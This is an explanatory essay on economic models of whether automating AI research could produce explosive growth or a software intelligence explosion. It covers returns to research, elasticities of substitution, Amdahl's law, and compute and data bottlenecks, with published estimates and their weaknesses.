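When tasks are complements, even unlimited progress on some of them has a limited effect. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did a certain set of tasks perfectly and for free while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of the economy's costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

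Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at half of all labour income, or a third of the economy. The table gives the one-time gain in output from making each free and unlimited.

| Elasticity of substitution | Software | All cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At an elasticity of one, both gains would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, which puts the gain from free cognitive work at about 19%. The figures in the last column vary too widely to rely on any one of them. They are also one-time gains that assume the rest of the economy stays the same. They leave out any new ideas that the extra cognitive work might produce, which matter most for a feedback loop.

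The few tasks that machines can't do would limit output far out of proportion to their number. If machines did 95% of tasks without limit but could never do the remaining 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks. These tasks need not be difficult to limit growth, as long as they are necessary and people still do them. Jones and Tonetti's candidates include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building.

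### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs that the economy is already heading for one. Unlike Jones's mechanism, his doesn't depend on research. Computers and software improve very quickly, and if they can readily replace workers and other inputs, businesses will use more and more of them. Eventually almost everything that goes into production is improving as quickly as computers do. If computers can't readily replace other inputs, making them faster eventually makes little difference.

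He derived five tests of whether this was happening and added a sixth for productivity growth that official statistics might have missed. He applied all six to US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour (elasticity above one) | Elasticity close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
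| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Share rising, especially for software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity surges in industries that use information technology | No broad surge | Negative |

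By extending the two positive trends, Nordhaus estimated that economic growth would not pass 20% a year for a century or more.

That estimate is weaker than the tests behind it, because a straight-line projection can't be expected to predict an acceleration. In Nordhaus's simulation, where capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, growth takes about 70 years to rise past the top of the chart. An economy could therefore be well on its way to a singularity and still look ordinary for decades. One of the two positive trends has also continued. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income in US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, although rising profits or housing costs could push up such figures even without AI.

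A singularity might not require capital to replace labour as easily as Nordhaus assumed. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from data that the economy produces as it grows. More capital generates more data, which makes capital more productive, and this loop can make output infinite in finite time even if data has diminishing returns. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks Nordhaus's indicators in *Tracking the economic singularity*, but cautions that signs consistent with explosive growth don't prove that it is coming. The indicators also measure the whole economy, so AI research could speed up inside a few companies for some time before national statistics showed it.

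### Jones's view in 2026

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by Jones, who wrote the 1995 equation, calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and says it could well raise the growth rate. But Jones expects this to take decades. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the country may have needed all these inventions just to keep growth from slowing. Jones and Tonetti's figures support this. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

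They also simulate the future, with automation speeding up both production and research. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones said in a talk with the same title as his paper that growth could explode, "but slowly".

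Even the slow scenario is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of total feedback that must exceed one for growth to explode without any increase in population. It is 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. Both scenarios assume that ideas get harder to find at the same rate (a β of 3). But a 1% gain in ideas makes machines about 10% more productive in the fast scenario, compared with 4% in the slow one, and this more than makes up for the difficulty of finding ideas.

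The underlying data are rough, too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool when firms had automated each task, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. This much uncertainty makes it hard to distinguish 0.95 from a number slightly above one.

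Critics who expect faster growth mostly accept the weak-links argument but disagree about how long the weak links will last. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this question. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor discusses a Jones scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones allows. The history of electricity and computers supports Jones, although both technologies, like Engelbart's tools, left most of the thinking to people.

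The weak links might not last long in AI research, because most of the work already takes place on computers. Companies could automate it long before the rest of the economy, and its β might be closer to that of chips than to that of the whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's condition to cases like this, where automation moves much faster in one sector than in the others.

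## When AI does the software research

Software research is all the work that improves AI models without adding or improving chips. If an AI company automated all of it, progress could still speed up with no human researchers and no additional computing power. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could then make the software more efficient again.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about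 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the second, because the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

### The loop in Jones's equation

Jones's equation needs only one change to describe this company. The number of researchers, *L*, becomes the amount of AI labour that the chips can supply, which is computing power, *H*, times algorithmic efficiency, *A*:

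*L* = *H* × *A*

Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

*Ȧ*/*A* = δ × *H*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

Since *H* stays fixed, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, which is the earlier condition with φ equal to 1. A 1% gain in efficiency adds exactly 1% to the workforce, a much tighter link than that between better farming and larger populations.

The ratio of the two exponents is called the *returns to research*:

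*r* = λ/β

*r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress speeds up when *r* is above one. In the example with the papers, *r* is about 0.6 in the case that slows down and 1.7 in the case that speeds up.

Values closer to one give gentler curves. Suppose λ is 1. If *r* is 1.2, then β is about 0.83, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about nine times as long as the first. If *r* is 0.8, then β is 1.25, and each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. The research organisation Forethought estimates that AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months. At that starting pace, a thousandfold gain would take about three years if *r* is 1.2 and about twelve if *r* is 0.8.

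Whether progress speeds up depends only on *r*, but how sharply it speeds up also depends on λ. If *r* is 1.2 and λ is 0.5, each doubling takes only 6% less time than the one before, and all the doublings together take about eighteen times as long as the first.

Some papers use *r* for something else. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is the exponent on *A* in the equation for *Ȧ*, or the total elasticity, which equals 1 + λ − β. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of one, but they can differ widely away from that threshold. Jones and Tonetti use a λ of 1 and a β of 3 for the whole economy, which gives returns to research of 0.33 and an exponent of −1.

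### Estimates from chess and other software

No fully automated AI company exists yet, so researchers estimate *r* from how quickly some kind of software has improved and how much human research went into it. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of the software's efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows by 30% a year and research effort by 20%, *r* is 1.5.

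*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tested this shortcut against fuller statistical methods. Its best data covered Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. The researchers measured efficiency by converting 255 estimates of the program's playing strength into the increases in computing speed that would have had the same effect, and they measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an *r* of 2.4. When they fitted Jones's equation to the whole record, they got an *r* of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

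The shortcut can go this wrong because even a research team of constant size makes some progress. If testing hadn't grown at all, the shortcut would have divided by zero and made *r* infinite. It works well only when effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time. The better estimate puts *r* for chess slightly below the threshold of one, but not by enough to rule out a value above it.

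For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field. They began with very broad assumptions about λ and β and used this small amount of data to narrow them.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Central value of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
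| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold at once) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The highest value has the weakest support. Its two-year doubling time combines the usual two-year figure for Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware. The value for reinforcement learning is also less relevant than it looks, because it measures how much practice a system needs rather than how much computing power it needs.

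Counting authors can also bias estimates of *r*. If a new field is defined narrowly, the count starts with few people, so the workforce seems to grow very quickly and *r* looks low. A broad definition has the opposite effect. Causation may also run both ways, since researchers tend to move into fields that are already progressing quickly.

The figures for the whole economy have a similar weakness. Research effort and productivity in the United States rose so closely together that 66 years of data are about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three independent years would be. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. If it did have an effect, *r* was about 0.25.

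Newer estimates cover language models, which matter most here. GovAI reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates and gives their value for language models as 1.9, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Of the three areas, only language models have a range entirely above one.

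GovAI averaged the three areas to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, which is hard to believe because some of them will duplicate one another's work. With the same *r* and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

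### Corrections for fixed computing power

These estimates can't be applied directly to the imaginary company. Most of them leave out some kinds of software progress, and all of them come from years when computing power was growing. Forethought raised its best guess for *r* to between 1 and 4 to account for the missing kinds of progress, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the company's computing power is fixed.

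In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started from the estimate for computer vision and made similar corrections one at a time.

| Correction | Value of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Models improve after their main training too, through fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
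| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers that open up new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

For the fourth correction, Davidson and Houlden used an OpenAI study that tracked the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of skill at recognising images. In that study, efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with 9 months in the estimate they started from, so they multiplied *r* by 9/16.

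The first correction is the largest and one of the least certain. It assumes that doubling training efficiency is as useful as quadrupling the number of AI workers. Davidson and Houlden chose this value as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested slightly less, and studies of human productivity, which suggested more. Without this correction, the calculation would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Their final range is wide, from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress would initially accelerate.

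### More workers or smarter ones

A company can use better software to run more AI workers or to make each worker smarter. Jones's equation represents additional workers much more naturally than smarter ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore objects that the software-only model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an actual intelligence explosion.

This could make the model too cautious or too optimistic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter and would presumably choose whichever mix of work helped most. Tadepalli points out that the model also assumes enough researchers can make up for any lack of ability. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original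 GPT models. If they couldn't, a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher might not replace one excellent researcher either.

Both points can be right at different stages. If AI systems already match the best human researchers, extra copies are valuable, and any gain in intelligence adds to that value. If they don't, counting copies overstates what they can do.

Davidson and Houlden try to include intelligence by converting it into an equivalent number of copies. If an improvement in capability speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of the software. This preserves the equation, but the result depends heavily on the conversion rate, which they have to guess in their first correction.

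Most estimates of *r* use the efficiency of *training* a model, but the size of the AI workforce depends on the efficiency of *running* one. More efficient training still helps, because the company can train a better model on the same chips. But to use the same equation, GovAI has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption it calls "potentially questionable".

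### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

Tadepalli separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. When AI gets better at a task it can already do, that therefore counts as efficiency, although most people would call it a gain in capability.

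In this model, the company keeps a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. People do the tasks AI can't, and the tasks are complements.

If only efficiency improves, the AI workforce grows without limit, but the tasks that still need people hold back progress, as they do in the wider economy. With *L* human researchers, an automated share *a* and an elasticity of substitution σ, total research can never exceed

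*L* / (1 − *a*)^(1 / (1 − σ))

For example, if AI does 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.61, the ceiling is about 370 times what the human researchers could do alone. Further efficiency gains can't raise that ceiling, so progress eventually slows as ideas keep getting harder to find.

If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of them. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of 9,000 more. Even if AI learns to do every task, the company has the equivalent of 10,000 researchers and can't add more. Ideas get harder to find, so with a workforce of fixed size, progress slows here too.

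The model therefore has two returns to a doubling of cumulative research effort. The *efficiency returns* are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles, which is *r* for running models. The *capability returns* are the number of times the ceiling set by human work doubles. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both are above one, and in the long run the lower one determines how quickly growth changes.

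To calculate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly AI has become more efficient. They imply that efficiency doubles about every 9.0 months, while research staff at leading AI companies have doubled about every 9.7 months. Dividing the staff doubling time by the efficiency doubling time gives 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability returns are harder to measure, because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth and more computing power for the rest. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work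 that still needs people. With a σ of 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). They fall to about 1.9 with the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both returns were above one in 49% of the runs, and efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on how widely each input varied. The efficiency result seems more useful. Even if AI quickly learns to do more research tasks, the loop could fade because the AI workforce grows too slowly.

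Even so, both measurements are fragile. The efficiency estimate of 1.07 comes from the same shortcut that overstated *r* for Stockfish almost threefold, and correcting a much smaller error could bring it below one. The two growth rates also cover different periods. The capability estimate uses 96 test tasks as a guide to all AI research, but METR chose tasks that it could score and time, and real projects can include long stretches of work that are hard to score or time.

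The model also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, though their share shrinks. If AI research became fully automated, human work would no longer set a ceiling, and the outcome would depend on the efficiency condition.

### From human research to automated research

Past data are a better guide to how quickly ideas get harder to find (β) than to the effect of duplicated effort (λ). The field mostly determines β, so changing who does the research might not alter it much, but λ could change completely. Copies of one AI model might duplicate one another's work more than people do, because they think alike, or less, because they can share results immediately.

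Researchers can usually estimate only *r*, the ratio between λ and β, from the data. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, many pairs of λ and β with the same *r* fit equally well. Researchers therefore can't take β from past data and combine it with a new λ for AI workers.

GovAI estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If AI could match expert researchers using that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them. No historical record shows what happens when a research field suddenly gets thousands of times more workers, and some problems have to be solved in sequence however many workers are available.

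Growing computing power also makes the historical record harder to interpret. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular improvements. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. Counting only that factor would put *r* at about 0.1. This is surely too low for a company that already has enormous data centres, because new methods that work best at large scale would still help it. But some past progress probably came from ideas that became useful only as computers grew, and a company with fixed computing power would have fewer such ideas to find.

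Some evidence supports extrapolating anyway. Forethought notes that transistors and solar panels have become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, over several orders of magnitude. Production isn't the same as research, but these cases show that a steady relationship between effort and progress can last a long time.

The historical estimates make it unlikely that *r* for AI software is as low as the 0.25 found for the whole economy, but they don't establish whether it would be above or below one after full automation. AI companies could test this more directly before they automate the rest of their research. They could give several research teams the same fixed computing power but different amounts of AI labour, then compare how much each team improves a model.

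## What could stop the loop

Returns to research above one guarantee acceleration only if AI labour can supply everything research needs. Research also takes experiments, training runs, data and, for now, people. A shortage of any of these could slow each cycle of the loop and still leave progress accelerating, but from a slower start. A worse shortage would limit how fast research could go, and progress would then stop accelerating, no matter how many AI researchers a company could run.

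### Work that stays slow

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. The project now takes 28 days, 20 for the people and 8 for the AI. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work *m* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*)

which is about 3.6 here. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Making the AI's part instant would save only eight more days and raise the factor to 5. Halving the human part, by giving AI ten more days' worth of work at the same tenfold speed, would cut the project to 19 days and raise the factor to 5.3. Extending automation helps more than perfecting it whenever *m* is greater than (1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*), which is 9 in this example.

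*s* is a share of the time the work used to take. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, but that doesn't make *s* 0.8, because researchers also spend time choosing problems, waiting for results and interpreting them.

If *s* stays fixed, the project can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). This is the ceiling in Tadepalli's model when tasks can't substitute for one another at all, and it ends the acceleration unless AI takes over the remaining work quickly enough.

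Training runs can take three months or more, according to GovAI, and adding researchers does not by itself shorten them. If every run always took three months, progress could keep speeding up only if each new model brought a bigger improvement than the last. Companies can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training. More efficient training also lets them reach a given capability in a shorter run. Forethought points out that better algorithms have made both training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so these delays might shrink as progress continues. The delays would then slow progress without ending its acceleration, but nobody has direct evidence of how far they can shrink.

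### Labour and experiment compute

Amdahl's law treats every step as fixed, so time saved on one can't shorten another. Research is often more flexible, because a team with little computing power can think harder about which experiments to run, and a team with plenty can choose less carefully and run more of them. To that extent, labour and compute are substitutes rather than complements.

Economists describe both cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If *E* is experiment compute and *L* is labour, from people or AI, research effort is

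*F* = (γ*E*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, which is above one for substitutes and below one for complements. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes *E*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ). The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when labour increases but experiment compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equal and have equal weight.

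| σ | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives a similar figure for the third row: an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up today's software progress about 30 times. But if λ and β are both 1, growth would slow to today's rate by the time efficiency had risen thirtyfold, or about five doublings, and it would keep slowing after that.

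Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ at leading AI companies, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company trying to save money will use more of it per researcher, especially if compute and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ as the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

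The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. In another version, researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so what matters is how many such experiments the company can afford. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra AI researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

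The two versions give opposite answers from the same history, in which companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The baseline version uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply, so the companies seem to have switched to the cheaper input. The second version uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment. Frontier models grew so fast that this cost rose faster than wages, so the companies seem to have paid more and more for something they couldn't do without.

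Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but the baseline estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculate compute prices differently. They also had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could invalidate both results. Whitfill and Wu are especially wary of the second result, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

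Their theory is more useful than their estimates because it shows how much depends on σ. If σ is above one, progress accelerates when *r* is above one, as before. If σ is below one, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So if σ is below one, a shortage of experiment compute would end the acceleration.

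The borderline case is less favourable than it looks in the table. When σ is exactly one, more labour can raise output without limit, but *r* × (1 − γ) must exceed one. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put γ at about two-thirds, based on compute's share of research spending. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, so *r* × (1 − γ) is between 0.4 and 0.6.

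### Getting more from each experiment

People who expect an explosion often reply that AI researchers would learn to use the same compute better. They could design experiments more carefully and skip those likely to fail. GovAI cites evidence that, in some situations, AI systems can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

Companies could also run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized test. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second version, but point out that a fixed gain of this kind changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. It would speed up research once. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to keep improving at predicting large-scale results from small-scale ones. GovAI thinks better predictions are plausible,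 but warns that small experiments may become less informative as frontier models grow.

More efficient algorithms don't necessarily remove the limit either. They let a company train a model of today's quality for less money, so it can run more experiments with such models. But they also improve the frontier model by the same proportion, so if useful experiments must stay close to the frontier, the company can't afford any more of them than before.

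Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now settle more than further modelling. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how many useful improvements each found. Another would test whether algorithms that do well in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. Only a few organisations could run the second test at full scale, because it needs enough compute to train a frontier model. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be informed guesses. METR has already looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no clear ones.

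### Algorithms that need bigger computers

Even if researchers could find better algorithms with small experiments, they might need more training compute to benefit from them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in language model training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the improvements they tested in small models reduced the compute needed by less than half. Combined, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with published estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

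They found much larger gains when they compared models of different sizes. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer cut the compute needed about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. If that trend continued up to the scale of 2023 frontier models, the saving would be 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, adds a factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The revised total is 3,360-fold, about half the figure Tadepalli used.

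The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. But if the pattern is right, measured algorithmic progress partly reflects growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of model on ever larger computers and discovers nothing new. Its models would seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but would show no efficiency gain when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

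Fixed compute could also make it harder to discover the algorithms that help most at scale. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that these also take the most compute to find and validate. A company limited to small training runs might test an algorithm as important as the Transformer, see only a modest gain and abandon it.

Cunningham and colleagues show what this could do to the loop with a deliberately extreme model. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute, capability is

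*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* is 10. Raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing. If the company then doubles its training compute, capability rises to 400. Beyond a certain point, better algorithms therefore don't help until the company adds more chips, and without those chips capability stops accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a good reply. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because their computers kept getting larger. With fixed compute, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. But nobody knows whether that search would be as productive.

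Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress might be only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve *r*, which could well rule out an explosion. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, for example, would put all of them below one. Davidson and Houlden's estimate already includes a correction of about this size, so halving it again would count the same problem twice. The limit on training compute seems more threatening than a shortage of compute for experiments, because experiments that use less compute or are better chosen wouldn't remove it.

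### Data

Much of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms may come from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He mainly credits its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. This is his judgement from experience, and he proposes checking it by training both old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

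Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, have since run an experiment much like that one. They combined public model designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At their largest compute budget, better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs and methods. Using the newest of both made training 15 times more efficient over the six years, or about 57% a year, well short of the 44 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. The models were very small, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text too. They also suspect that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible.

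If data drives much of the progress, extra AI labour may not be able to speed it all up. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much filtering a fixed collection can help. GovAI reports that after 2028, the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies also pay doctors, programmers and other experts to write examples of their work, but Millidge doubts that such examples can cover every human skill. Gaps in these examples could delay the automation of AI research, since there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that shows how good researchers choose what to work on.

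AI is well suited to other data work. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that automated researchers could find many improvements to datasets by training on different versions and comparing the results. In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check which ones succeed.

Forethought expects data to slow an explosion for two reasons. Companies now improve their data largely by extracting what human experts already know, and AI that surpasses those experts will have to produce better examples from scratch. AI also learned existing methods from millions of explanations and code samples. New methods will lack these, so AI may at first be worse at using its own inventions. Forethought doubts that these problems would more than double the length of an explosion, and argues that they wouldn't end the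 acceleration because the handicap would be about the same at every step.

The argument is valid if that last assumption holds. Suppose each doubling of efficiency would otherwise take 11% less time than the one before, as it does when *r* is 1.2 and λ is 1. If the lack of human data makes every doubling take 50% longer, each one is still 11% shorter than the last. But if good data gets harder to produce, adding a further 15% to the time with each doubling, each one takes about 2% longer than the last and progress slows. Forethought gives reasons to expect the percentage delay to stay constant, but no measurements.

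### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two algorithms, where the compute costs of the two add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Amdahl's law applies here too, with compute in place of time. If two algorithms each use half the compute and AI makes the second one ten times more efficient, the whole system becomes 1.8 times more efficient. Further improvements to the second algorithm can never make the system more than twice as efficient as it was originally. Progress may accelerate for a while, but it stalls unless AI also learns to improve the first algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

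A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. If the low-level code that runs a model uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double the code's efficiency. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Gains like this are useful, but they can't sustain a loop for long. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much more.

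Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when making a finished model run faster. Checking a new model design takes many more. An experiment by METR suggests that even gains that are easier to check can run out quickly. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but its returns diminished much more slowly.

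The agents' results come from a single run on one task. They also show the limits of only one generation of AI, whereas the loop depends on how much further the next generation gets. If each new model finds improvements that its predecessor missed, overall progress could accelerate even while each agent's progress levels off. If new models mostly find the same improvements faster, the gains will shrink with each cycle, as they do for the self-optimising compiler.

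### Narrow and broad capability

The feedback loop requires only that AI get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from *broad* capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow progress could accelerate even if broad progress didn't, especially if AI improved mainly at tasks where it could check its own work, such as programming and mathematics.

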